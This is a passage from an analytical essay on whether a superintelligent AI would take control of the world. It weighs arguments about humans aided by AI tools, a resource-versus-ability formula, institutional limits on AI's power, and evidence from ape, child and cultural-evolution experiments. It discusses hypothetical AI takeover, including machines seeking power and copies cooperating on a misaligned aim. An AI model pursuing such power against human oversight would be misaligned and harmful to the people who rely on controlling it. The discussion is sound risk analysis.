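Ngo's concession that humans also needed a drive to survive and thrive is therefore important. Instrumental convergence can replace that drive only in machines that consistently pursue long-term aims, and making a machine smarter does not by itself give it such aims. Pinker, Zador and LeCun have shown this, but they go too far when they conclude that the danger is a fantasy, since people may well build such machines deliberately because they are useful.

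### Humans with AI tools

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept for the sake of argument that someone will build an AI with long-term goals of its own. They think this AI would have to compete with humans who have plenty of AI with short-term goals. Most people, in their view, instead compare it with humans alone, as if a struggle over the future were a chess match in which people couldn't use their own programs.

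Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if it leads to a product that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. A long-term goal needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out. They imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. They don't think the first would have much of an advantage.

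One objection is that the world is too unpredictable for very long plans to be worth much. In weather forecasting, a sophisticated model easily beats a rule of thumb for the next few days, but its advantage shrinks as the forecast reaches further ahead. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, a forecaster whose measurements are ten times as accurate can see between six and seven days further ahead. Another tenfold improvement adds only the same number of days. If politics and business work like this, a planner a hundred times as able as a person might see only a little further into the future.

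This is a good argument against the idea of a machine that foresees everything, but a weaker one against a machine that reacts quickly, tries many things at once and keeps whatever works. When the future is hard to predict, money and allies become more valuable because they are useful however things turn out. A reader commented under the essay that an AI has to find only one plan that gives it a large advantage, whereas Barak and Edelman have to show that no such plan exists.

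Barak and Edelman also doubt that current training methods will readily produce long-range planners. A system rewarded only at the end of a long series of actions will rarely get any reward to learn from if each action risks a dead end. With a 1 percent risk at each step, about 37 percent of attempts get through 100 steps and about 0.004 percent get through 1,000. Developers therefore reward systems for short pieces of work, and Barak and Edelman expect the systems to pursue what earned the reward. Their example is GPT-3, an early language model that learned to predict the next word. After ten repetitions of "blah", the next word is very easy to predict, so a model trying to maximize its total score might write "blah" forever. GPT-3 didn't do this because its training had rewarded each prediction separately.

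But Tarsney describes how people can turn a short-term system into a long-term one without retraining it. A user gives a language model an objective, the model writes a plan, and other software carries out the plan and reports back so that the model can revise it. The long-term goal then comes from the user's instructions rather than from the model's training. This may make the goal itself less worrying, but it also makes systems with long-term goals much easier to build than Barak and Edelman's argument suggests.

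Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also computer scientists, go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI. They make an exception for chess, where a human in a joint team can hardly do better than defer to the machine. Barak and Edelman suggest in a footnote that the human half of such teams has become superfluous. If the person only agrees with the AI, the pair is no stronger than the AI alone, and the human's control depends entirely on whether the AI does what the human wants.

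The tools help people only if people can trust them. Barak and Edelman reply that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Humanity took thousands of years to discover quantum mechanics, for example, but undergraduates learn it in a few terms. Their ideal AI adviser recommends a decision and explains how it will improve something a manager can measure, such as market share. This works well for a proof or for a bridge that must carry a certain load. It works badly for strategies, which by Barak and Edelman's own definition nobody can assess until afterwards. They would reply that machines have little advantage there anyway. The troublesome cases lie between the two, where skill still makes a large difference but the work is too long or too strange for a person to check. Suppose a bank asks one AI system to look for hidden flaws in a million lines of code written by another. If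 both systems come from the same developer and had similar training, they may share the same faults, and nobody at the bank can tell.

Barak and Edelman are right that a superintelligence would face humans equipped with AI tools, so any version of the argument that compares it with unaided humans exaggerates the gap. How much the tools narrow that gap depends on whether people can still judge the tools' work.

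### Ability against resources

A simple formula shows how an advantage in ability can make up for a shortage of resources, or fail to. It illustrates the trade-off and doesn't predict anything, since nobody knows how to measure the quantities in it. Let *a* be the ability of a machine that wants control and *R* its resources, meaning money, hardware, weapons, allies and so on. Let *b* and *S* be the ability and the resources of the people who oppose it. The chance that the machine wins is

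p = (aR)^m / ((aR)^m + (bS)^m)

The exponent *m* sets how reliably the side with the larger product wins. If *m* is close to 0, the contest is close to a coin toss, and if *m* is large, that side almost always wins. If *m* = 1, the odds are the ratio of the two products.

Suppose the machine has one hundredth of the humans' resources. If it is ten times as able, the products of ability and resources are 10 for the machine and 100 for the humans, and the machine wins about 9 percent of the time. If it is a hundred times as able, the products are equal and it wins half the time. The table starts from these two cases and then changes one assumption after another.

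| Situation (m = 1) | a | R | b | S | Chance the machine wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine ten times as able | 10 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 9% |
| Machine a hundred times as able | 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 50% |
| The same, but AI tools make people ten times as able | 100 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| The same, but the machine has gained ten times the resources | 100 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 50% |
| The tools change sides and take half the humans' resources | 100 | 51 | 1 | 50 | 99% |

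The third row expresses Barak and Edelman's argument in numbers. Tools that multiply human ability by ten undo nine tenths of the machine's advantage. This assumes that the tools work when people need them. If there is a one in five chance that they don't, the figure rises from 9 percent to 17 percent. In the last row, people are worse off than if they had no tools at all, because they had put the tools in charge of things that the machine now controls.

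The formula also covers only one contest. If the machine can try ten times, with a 9 percent chance each time, it has a 61 percent chance of winning at least once. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether people can recover from a defeat, and on whether a failed attempt alerts them in time to prevent the next one. Changing *m* also makes a large difference. With *m* = 2, the 9 percent in the first row falls to 1 percent, though the odds in an even contest stay at 50 percent.

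The formula multiplies ability by resources, so a machine with no resources has no chance, however clever it is. This may underestimate the machine, since a clever prisoner can sometimes talk a guard into opening the door. But if the formula is right, people might be able to stay in control by keeping *R* small, whatever happens to *a*.

### Limits on what AI may do

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that what matters is not intelligence but power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, humans would lose control in two steps. First, increasingly capable AI systems would acquire ever more power. Then powerful systems would act against human interests. People who worry about superintelligence tend to think that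 nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to prevent the second by giving machines the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful about preventing the first. They expect capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely but think people can still decide what the systems are allowed to do.

Narayanan and Kapoor use nuclear reactors as an example. Some parts of a reactor need faster reactions than any human has, so engineers build narrow automatic systems for those parts, and people keep control of the plant as a whole. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI in this way, and they expect the change to be slow. Electricity took nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them. A program can learn to play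 chess better than any human within hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because engineers can't let a car learn by crashing.

Pinker makes a cruder version of the point in Popular Science, saying that without human cooperation a power-hungry AI would be "an impotent brain in a vat". He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines a superintelligent AI that designs a better chip to run on, then realises somebody has to manufacture it in a plant that needs enormous amounts of energy and materials from all over the world.

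A machine's need for human cooperation protects people only if the machine can't easily get that cooperation. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. They give little weight to earlier tests of persuasion, in which participants gave up nothing or at most a £20 bonus, which went to charity. They make the same prediction about forecasting geopolitical events, where they think skilled humans are already close to the limit of what anyone can know. Both predictions are specific enough to be tested, unlike much of this debate. Even if they are right about persuasion, a machine could still gain a lot of power by offering people things that are in their interests, at least at first.

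Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that certain advanced AI systems are already centres of power themselves, not just instruments of existing institutions, because they shape information and coordinate behaviour on a large scale. This may be an overstatement, since companies own those systems and can change them. But a system that selects what millions of people read has power in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and it gained that power without having to defeat anyone.

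A year and a half later, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still hold that human and organisational change, more than progress in capabilities, sets the pace, but they are less relaxed about institutions. The 2025 essay argued that keeping AI under control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They now write that adapting to advanced AI "will require dramatic institutional change", and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, although expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that AI agents produced in their first tests. Adapting to AI is a different aim from keeping it under control. But if institutions are what stop capable systems from becoming powerful, it matters that three of the people whose arguments rely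 most on institutions think they need serious reform.

The essay also shows why reform could do both good and harm. AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to know how to make testing faster so that patients benefit sooner. That is a sensible goal, but it is also a proposal to loosen a limit because AI has increased the benefits that the limit delays. People in every other industry will make similar proposals, and some will be less well-meant.

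Competition makes this worse. Suppose ten firms each require a person to approve everything their AI systems do. A firm that drops the rule saves 10 million dollars a year, but the added risk of a disaster gives each of the ten firms an expected loss of 2 million. Dropping the rule leaves that firm 8 million better off whatever the others do, so all ten drop it. Each then saves 10 million but has expected losses of 20 million, which leaves it 10 million worse off than if they had all kept the rule. Grace of AI Impacts expects something similar with goal-directed AI. She thinks buyers will avoid the most single-minded systems because they would be hard to handle, but will probably still choose systems that are more independent than would be best for society, because some of the harm falls on other people.

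Barak and Edelman accept a version of the same point. They think the danger of losing control depends on whether a country or company that used only short-term AI would be at a severe disadvantage, and they expect that it wouldn't be. If they are right, keeping the limits puts firms at little disadvantage, and most will keep them. But if long-term systems turn out to be much more useful, tools and institutions both become weaker protections.

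A government can impose the same rule on all competing firms, so they don't have to agree on one among themselves. Fear of accidents also discourages firms from loosening control, because they know that one careless firm can ruin business for the whole industry. Russell recalls that Italy gave up nuclear power after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, and that from 1991 to 2010 the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the earlier rate. But countries have no government above them to impose a common rule, and a state that believes its rival is about to gain a military advantage may decide that caution is the greater risk.

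Narayanan and Kapoor have found a gap in the argument, because capability doesn't become power until someone provides money, access or authority. Their remedy works as long as people want to keep withholding these, and accidents help remind them why they should. Butterick expects a dominating AI to cause no visible trouble for a long time, since it would depend on people and would do better to keep them supplied with things they like. In that case, no accident like Chernobyl would push people to tighten the rules.

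## Experiments with apes, children and groups of people

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute people's power to knowledge and tools, not to better brains than their ancestors had. This is partly a claim about the human past, and an alternative to the idea that humans dominate other animals because each human is cleverer than each ape. Psychologists can't rerun human evolution to find out which is right, but they can give apes and children the same problems and watch groups of people of different sizes try to improve a tool.

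### Cumulative culture and the cognitive niche

Joseph Henrich, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study how cultures evolve, attribute human abilities to *cumulative culture*, meaning knowledge and tools that improve over generations because people copy and build on what others made. They argue that nobody is clever enough to invent a kayak or work out how to make a poisonous root safe to eat alone. People can do these things because they inherit many small improvements, often from ancestors who didn't know why they worked. Henrich often cites European explorers who starved where local people lived well. Sir John Franklin's crews, trapped in the Canadian Arctic in the 1840s, were presumably as intelligent as the Inuit, but they hadn't grown up learning how to hunt seals through the ice, and they all died.

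Pinker gives individual reasoning a larger role. He argues that humans occupy a *cognitive niche*, living by outwitting plants and animals. A hunter who understands cause and effect can design a trap in an afternoon, while a species needs many generations to evolve a defence. The design is more useful if the hunter can describe it to others, and the hunter gains more from describing it to people who cooperate. So Pinker thinks that reasoning, language and cooperation evolved together, each making the others more useful.

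Pinker and Henrich both allow that people think and that culture accumulates, but they disagree about how much of human success depends on understanding and how much on faithful copying. This matters for the argument that smarter machines will take control, because a machine that reasons much better than people would have most of what Pinker thinks made humans dominant. On Henrich's account, it would also need a large stock of inherited knowledge and others to learn from.

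### Toddlers against apes

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans in African and Indonesian sanctuaries and to 105 German children aged two and a half. The children could talk but were years away from school. They should have done better than the apes on every task if humans simply have more general intelligence, but only on the social tasks if humans have evolved a special talent for learning from one another.

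| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to get a reward out of reach | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Using a noise to find a hidden reward | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching someone solve it | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Grasping what someone tried and failed to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

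The children were far better than the chimpanzees at learning by watching but only matched them on physical problems, which is surprising because human brains are about three times as large as those of apes. However, the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the children were toddlers. Human adults would beat any chimpanzee at most of these physical tasks. Herrmann and colleagues think that children reach the adult level by using their social skills to learn what adults know. That's plausible, but they tested each child at only one age, so they couldn't separate the effect of culture from that of continued brain development.

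The scoring also makes some differences look smaller, because a participant could succeed by guessing on 90 percent of the physical tasks but on only a third of the social ones. Suppose a child knows which of two cups holds the food 60 percent of the time, a chimpanzee knows 40 percent of the time, and both guess otherwise. They will score 80 and 70 percent, so a gap of 20 points shrinks to 10. But guessing can't explain all the results, because the chimpanzees did better than the children at three of the physical tasks.

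Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer later gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which scored much like the apes (*Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, 2012). Monkeys may be cleverer than most people assume, or the battery may be too coarse to pick up differences in reasoning. If it is too coarse, the tie between children and chimpanzees means less.

Herrmann and colleagues also concede that the human speciality might be understanding hidden causes, including other people's intentions. The children were better than the apes at judging from a noise or a shape where a reward was, which doesn't involve other minds. This reading would fit Pinker's view. Dogs beat chimpanzees at the social tasks but do worse at the physical ones, and they have no technology, so a talent for social tasks can't be enough to produce it.

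The experiment therefore supports Henrich on one important point. Small children are far ahead of apes in learning from others before they are clearly ahead in handling objects. However, individual brains also do the work of learning from others. If *intelligence* covers everything that separates humans from mice, as Yudkowsky and Soares use the word, then Herrmann and colleagues have shown which part of intelligence develops first, not that intelligence is unimportant.

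### The chimpanzee who remembered numbers

A more dramatic claim, that chimpanzees have better working memory than people, comes from a 2007 experiment by Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa. A computer showed five numerals for about a fifth of a second and then covered them with white squares. The player had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals underneath. Ayumu, a young chimpanzee, got about 79 percent of the trials right, and none of nine humans came close.

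But Ayumu had practised for many sessions, and the humans hadn't practised at all. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, trained two people on the task, and they matched Ayumu. Collins (2024) reports in *Humans 1, Chimps 0* that another pair of researchers then trained two students to do better than the chimpanzee. Collins had spread the original claim himself in a 2012 blog post with the opposite title. In 2020, the philosopher Magnus Vinding still used that claim in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* to argue that humans don't owe their position simply to being smarter.

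*On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) reviews the evidence and concludes that chimpanzees can hold about two items in mind, give or take one, roughly the level of a child of four or five. For human adults, it uses the traditional figure of seven, give or take two. These numbers depend on the task. In a test described in The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own*, chimpanzees had to remember which boxes they had already searched. The best of them remembered at least four, and one young chimpanzee more than seven.

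So the range for chimpanzees is wide, but there is no longer a good case that they are superior to humans. If Read and colleagues are roughly right, adult humans have a large individual advantage that would not show up in tests on toddlers. It would help with anything that requires keeping several steps in mind at once, including making a tool out of parts and following an explanation.

### A puzzle box in three stages

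Cumulative culture requires learners who can build on the last solution as well as copy it. In 2012, Dean, Kendal and colleagues tested this with a box that gave better rewards at each of three stages (*Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*). Pushing a door sideways released the first reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further, to the second, and turning a dial let it slide to the third. The apes and monkeys could win carrot, then apple, then grapes. The children, aged three and four, could win stickers that got bigger and prettier at each stage.

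One of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage after 30 hours with the box. No capuchin monkey reached it in 53 hours, while 15 of 35 children reached it in two and a half hours. In another four groups of chimpanzees, a trained female showed the others all three stages, but this made little difference.

The children treated the box as a shared task. Dean and colleagues counted 23 occasions on which one child told another what to do ("push that button there") and 215 on which a child gave a sticker away. They saw no chimpanzee or monkey voluntarily give food to another. All 15 children who reached the last stage had copied others, received instruction or been given stickers. None of this applied to seven of the eight children who never solved the first stage.

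Dean and colleagues conclude that teaching, imitation and generosity caused the children's success. The difference between species is convincing, but the comparison among the children is weaker evidence because the experimenters didn't randomly assign which children got help. The children who got furthest also lost the most stickers to scroungers. Progress correlated more strongly with losing stickers (0.8) than with receiving instruction (0.6), though losing stickers presumably didn't improve anyone's performance. Perhaps some children spent more time at the box, and so solved more of it, heard more advice and had more stickers to lose.

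Zwirner and Thornton (2015), in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, did control who got help. They asked adults to build baskets that would carry as much rice as possible, in chains where each person could learn from the people before. Some were taught, some could imitate, and some could only examine finished baskets. Teaching made the baskets sturdier, but carrying capacity improved just as much when people could only examine earlier baskets. An adult can look at a basket and work out what is wrong with it, which favours Pinker's emphasis on reasoning.

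Chimpanzees are better at learning from others than the puzzle box experiment suggests. The primatologist Victoria Horner told Discover, in *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, that they have the right elements but need more time to invent something and more demonstrations to pass it on. She thought cumulative culture must be extremely rare in other species, but that the experiment hadn't shown it to be absent.

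Later work supports her view of the demonstrations. Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, put a kind of vending machine in the enclosures of two groups of chimpanzees in Zambia, 66 animals in all. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open, put the ball in and push the drawer shut. None did so in three months, although both groups broke off the lid and took peanuts that way. The researchers then trained one female in each group, and 14 other chimpanzees learned the skill. Rachel first succeeded after watching nine successful attempts, while Renate watched 406 and never learned.

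Cumulative culture requires animals to switch to better methods as well as learn existing ones. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, chimpanzees learned a laborious way of getting a token out of a box and then saw a quicker one, but only a small minority switched. When the old method became much less efficient, most of those that had watched a skilled chimpanzee did switch. Dean and colleagues had found no sign of this reluctance to switch with their box, so it may depend on how well established the first habit is.

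Chimpanzees therefore have weaker forms of some of the abilities behind human culture. A modest increase in each might be enough for cultural improvements to start accumulating, in which case the visible gap between the two species would be much larger than the difference between their minds.

### Group size and the case of Tasmania

If success depends on what a population knows, a larger population should know more. In 2004 Henrich proposed a model of how this might work. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but by luck or insight a few are better, and a larger group produces more of these. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is

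Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

N is the number of learners, and ln N is its natural logarithm. α measures how far a typical copy falls short, and β measures how much the copies vary. The skill holds steady when N = e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is 8 times β, that takes about 1,670 people. For a harder skill, where α is 9 times β, it takes about 4,550. An island of 4,000 people would keep the first skill and gradually lose the second, even if they were as clever as people elsewhere.

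Henrich's example was Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than ten thousand years ago. He argued that the Tasmanians later lost bone tools and other useful technology because too few people remained to keep the skills going. If so, Tasmania is close to a natural experiment in which technology declined while brains stayed the same.

The archaeology is disputed. According to a recent review cited in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, simple bone tools did disappear, but Tasmanians went on making more complex things, including canoes, clothes and stone tools. This doesn't look like a general decline, and people may also give up a tool because they no longer need it.

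Laboratory results are no more settled. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had 366 male students design arrowheads and fishing nets on a computer, in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. According to *Bigger groups make better tools* in Science News Explores, each student watched a demonstration and then played 15 rounds, seeing the others' designs and scores after each one. Most students' first designs were worse than the one demonstrated, but students in groups of 8 or 16 ended with designs at least as good, and the two sizes did about equally well. Henrich, who wasn't involved, concluded that "it's better to be social than smart", also noting that Neanderthals had lived in smaller groups than ancient humans.

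Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the same data and found that larger groups did worse. The choice of measure could matter in such experiments. If each person has a 10 percent chance of producing an excellent design, a pair has a 19 percent chance of producing at least one and a group of 16 has an 81 percent chance, even if nobody learns from anyone else. So a larger group's best design can be better than a smaller group's without any accumulation of knowledge.

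Other experiments also disagree about whether people improve more when they can learn from more predecessors. In one by Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues, summarised in *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, people learned complex tasks such as tying knots, and improved much more over the generations if they could learn from five predecessors rather than one. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports the reverse for paper planes. Flight distances improved about as much when each person saw one earlier plane as when people worked alone, but did not improve when each person saw two or four. The likely explanation is that people could not keep several designs in mind and so copied less selectively.

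Comparisons of real societies are mixed too. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution*, found that among 40 farming and herding peoples, larger populations had more tools and more complex tools. Andersson and Read say that evidence from peoples who don't produce their own food goes against the hypothesis. One possible reason for the mixed results is that researchers have counted local populations rather than the wider networks they belong to. A camp of 30 people who regularly meet their neighbours may be part of a network of thousands. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* simulated Central African hunter-gatherers and found that contact between distant camps could preserve complex culture even when few people lived in the area.

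A weaker claim, that groups can make things no single member could, has better support. *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) compared people with simple learning programs at designing virtual artefacts. The study found that groups made more complex artefacts than any isolated person could in the same time. Groups did best when they were large and only partly connected, so that different people could try different approaches before comparing results. The study also found that human reasoning played an important part in innovation, which is notable because Boyd is one of the main defenders of the cultural explanation.

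These results favour a mixture of the two explanations over either extreme. Individual minds made cumulative culture possible, and most of the growth in human power since then came from that culture. The results count against explaining the whole difference between people and chimpanzees by the abilities of individual brains.

### Vinding's step from zero to one

Vinding argues that AI cannot repeat the step that separated humans from chimpanzees. In his view, the two most important differences are that humans have a symbolic language in which to develop complex ideas and technology that improves over time. Chimpanzees have neither, and the step from having none to having some can be taken only once. Future machines may understand biology better than people do, but biologists have already gone from knowing nothing of evolution to understanding its basic principles. Similarly, a machine may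 harvest more energy than today's civilisation, but it would be doing more of something people already do.

Vinding concludes that people will be able to understand machines far better than chimpanzees understand people, because physics, economics and game theory apply to any possible intelligence. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that goldfish fail to understand humans mainly because they can't think abstractly at all. Vinding also concludes that a single machine is unlikely to leap ahead of everyone suddenly, because the human leap took thousands of years of exchange between brains and wasn't the work of a single improved brain. He uses chess ratings to question the common claim that human abilities span only a narrow range, but he says none of this is a reason for complacency about AI.

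This is a good objection to the idea that AI will be as incomprehensible to people as parliament is to a chimpanzee, but a much weaker one to the claim that AI will take control. An investor may understand exactly how a high-speed trading firm makes money and still lose to it every day. And a difference that Vinding would call merely quantitative can decide a conflict, as when one army has muskets and the other has machine guns.

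The claim that apes have no cumulative culture is also doubtful. The chimpanzees in Zambia learned a skill from each other that they had not found in three months of trying. Henrich's formula shows how a difference of degree can look like a difference in kind. With N fixed, a species whose copying errors are slightly too large loses every complicated skill and appears to have no cumulative culture, while one that copies slightly better accumulates more each century. Past that threshold, further improvements in copying still matter in the formula, because they make skills grow faster.

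Yudkowsky thinks brains deserve credit that others give to culture. In 2017 he used the comparison with chimpanzees to answer François Chollet, an AI researcher who had argued that most human intelligence resides in civilisation rather than in individual brains. Yudkowsky replied that human brains do much better than other primates' brains in an extremely wide range of environments, including many for which natural selection never prepared them.

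An old experiment supports the view that culture helps only a mind that can absorb it. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg brought a young chimpanzee, Gua, into their home and raised her for nine months alongside their baby son. Gua never learned to speak, but the boy began to imitate her food bark. One chimpanzee and one child don't prove much, but later attempts to raise apes among people haven't given them human-level technical skills either.

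But Yudkowsky's reply doesn't show that a better brain is enough. The writer David Chapman, quoted in the online discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. He exaggerates, since people had fire and spears for much of that time, and *The human socio-cognitive niche* (Whiten and Erdal, 2012) traces good evidence of butchery with stone tools back about 1.8 million years. Still, Chapman is right that the largest gains in power came in the last few thousand years, far too quickly for changes in inborn intelligence to explain them.

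### AI systems as a population

A newly built machine starts with much of what people have written, so it doesn't have to wait hundreds of thousands of years for culture to build up. One participant in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* calls this a "culture overhang" and adds that someone with today's code and computers in 1950 might not have got much out of them, because there was no internet to train on. This supports Henrich's view of where ability comes from, but the machine's head start makes that view much less reassuring.

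AI systems can also copy skills in a way that no human can. Another participant says it takes 20 to 30 years to train a human expert, and the next expert takes just as long. A trained model is a file, so its owner can copy it in minutes and run as many copies as the hardware allows.

Exact copying removes the loss in Henrich's model. The typical shortfall α is zero for an exact copy, and developers can keep the old version whenever a new one turns out worse. A population of AI systems therefore doesn't need 1,670 members, or any other minimum, to keep its knowledge. Copying alone adds nothing to that knowledge, so the population still has to try new things to improve.

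Sharing new knowledge is harder than copying old knowledge. When one copy of a model learns something while working for a customer, that knowledge isn't automatically available to the other copies. Someone has to save it where they can read it, or use it to train the next version. Developers can also train one model on another model's answers. All of these methods are much faster than teaching people in school, but at present people own the files, servers and training runs, and can decide what passes through them.

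Sixteen copies of one model also differ from sixteen researchers because the copies may all try the same approach. If sixteen people each have an independent 10 percent chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one will is 81 percent, but it stays at 10 percent for sixteen copies that all try the same approach. Developers can help by varying the instructions and adding randomness, but the copies may still share a blind spot that no amount of variation removes. Derex and Boyd's finding about partly connected groups suggests that sharing everything instantly might even slow discovery, although they tested people. The overload that probably held back the makers of paper planes should be less of a problem for systems that can compare thousands of designs.

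The last limit is the world outside the computer. A system can check a mathematical proof as fast as its hardware allows, but a new crop takes a season to grow. Some human know-how has also never been written down, such as how a good welder can tell from the sound that something is wrong.

The cultural explanation weakens the version of the steering-wheel argument in which a single machine with a better mind gains power over people, just as humans with better minds gained power over apes. If most human power came from accumulated knowledge, a clever machine cut off from everyone else would be more like one of Franklin's sailors than like humanity. Vinding is right that this makes a sudden takeover by one isolated system less likely.

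The same explanation offers little reassurance about a large population of AI systems. If copying, memory and the exchange of ideas made humans powerful, then systems that copy without errors, don't die and could exchange what they learn within hours have more of these advantages, as well as more of what IQ tests measure. The argument then needs the extra premise that the systems use these advantages together and against people. Copies might cooperate easily if they share a misaligned aim, but those working for rival companies might keep secrets from each other, as rival human engineers do.

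It also matters whether people keep learning from the machines. People can take part in a cumulative culture while contributing little to it. Hardly anyone who takes antibiotics could have discovered them, but relying on chemists doesn't usually make patients lose control of their lives. Human knowledge will grow along with that of AI systems if the systems explain their findings in terms that people can check and use. But if they increasingly share findings with one another in forms that nobody can follow, people will be in Gua's position, surrounded by a culture they can't take part in.

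## Extinctions, numbers and survival: the record of other species

The chimpanzee Gua lived in a house because people put her there, and few animals have had much more control over their dealings with humans. Fossils and population counts show how widely humans have prevailed over other species. It is much less clear from this evidence whether intelligence is the reason, because humans brought many other things with them wherever they went.

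### The loss of the large mammals

For 30 million years or more, every continent except Antarctica had many kinds of very large animals. Most of them died out within the last 50,000 years. In *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024) count 57 recent species of plant-eating land mammal that weighed a tonne or more, of which only 11 survived to the year 1000. The survivors include elephants, rhinoceroses and the common hippopotamus, but mammoths and giant ground sloths died out. Plants and small animals were almost unaffected, which is unusual for an extinction on this scale and is one reason to suspect that hunters were responsible.

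The main rival explanation is climate, since the last ice age ended during the same period. Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014) compared the two in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*. They mapped 177 mammal species of 10 kilograms or more that disappeared, either worldwide or from a whole continent, between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. They calculated the share of large mammals lost in each of 229 countries and states, and tested whether that share depended more on how much the climate had changed since the coldest part of the ice age or on how long humans and their extinct relatives had lived there.

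In sub-Saharan Africa, where humans evolved, no country lost more than 13 percent. Losses were heavier in Europe and Asia, where *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals had lived long before modern humans came. They were heaviest in Australia and the Americas, where modern humans were the first humans to arrive, and Uruguay lost 78 percent. Human history alone accounted for 64 percent of the variation between countries. Climate alone accounted for 20 percent and made a visible difference only in Europe and Asia. A common explanation is that African animals evolved alongside humans as they slowly became better hunters, while animals such as ground sloths had no reason to fear the humans who arrived with spears.

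The 64 percent is weaker evidence than it looks. Sandom and colleagues reduced human history to three categories, and the one with the heaviest losses consists almost entirely of Australia and the Americas. Anything else those continents have in common would predict the losses about as well. Texas and Uruguay aren't fully independent tests either, because neighbouring places shared many species. The effect of human history remained after Sandom and colleagues corrected for this, but the correction can't make up for the small number of continents.

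The dates are better evidence. Those for the extinctions below come from Svenning and colleagues, and all are in years ago.

| Place | Most large animals disappeared | People arrived |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Australia and New Guinea | 60,000–40,000 | 72,000–44,000 |
| The Americas | from 20,000–15,000, with some survivors until 7,000–5,000 | at least 15,000 |
| New Caledonia | about 3,000 | about 3,000 |
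| Madagascar | about 1,000 | 1,500, or much earlier (disputed) |
| New Zealand | about 600 | about 750 |

A climatic explanation would need a different disaster for each row of the table, including one in New Zealand in the late Middle Ages for which nobody has found evidence. It would also have to explain why earlier ice ages did so little harm. Elephants and their relatives lived continuously in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million, through many violent swings in climate, and disappeared from both continents during the most recent swing.

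Not everyone accepts this. Prescott, Williams and colleagues (2012), in *Quantitative global analysis of the role of climate and people*, found that human arrival and climate together fit the pattern best. *Destructive by nature?* describes two recent, elaborate modelling studies, one attributing the extinctions to climate and the other to humans. The papers that blame humans also come from fewer independent researchers than a list of them suggests. Jens-Christian Svenning co-wrote the 2014 study and led the 2024 review, and Rhys Lemoine, who led the modelling study that blames humans, co-wrote the review.

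In the summer of 2026, two teams of archaeologists reached very different conclusions about whether early people in the Americas hunted large animals. Metin Eren and colleagues reviewed all 15 North American sites where tools of the Clovis people, who lived about 13,000 years ago, lie with the remains of mammoths or similar animals. They couldn't rule out scavenging at any of them, according to Archaeology's *Did Clovis People Hunt Large Animals?* (2026). The wear on the stone points could come from butchering a carcass or being dropped on the ground, and nobody has found a point stuck in a bone. Ben Potter, James Chatters and colleagues looked at 50 sites from Alaska to South America and concluded that the largest plant-eaters supplied 83 to 88 percent of the food. In University of Alaska Fairbanks' *First Americans hunted largest game through Western Hemisphere*, Potter points out that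 mammoths and ground sloths were rare but dominate the remains at the sites, whereas rabbits and mice hardly appear.

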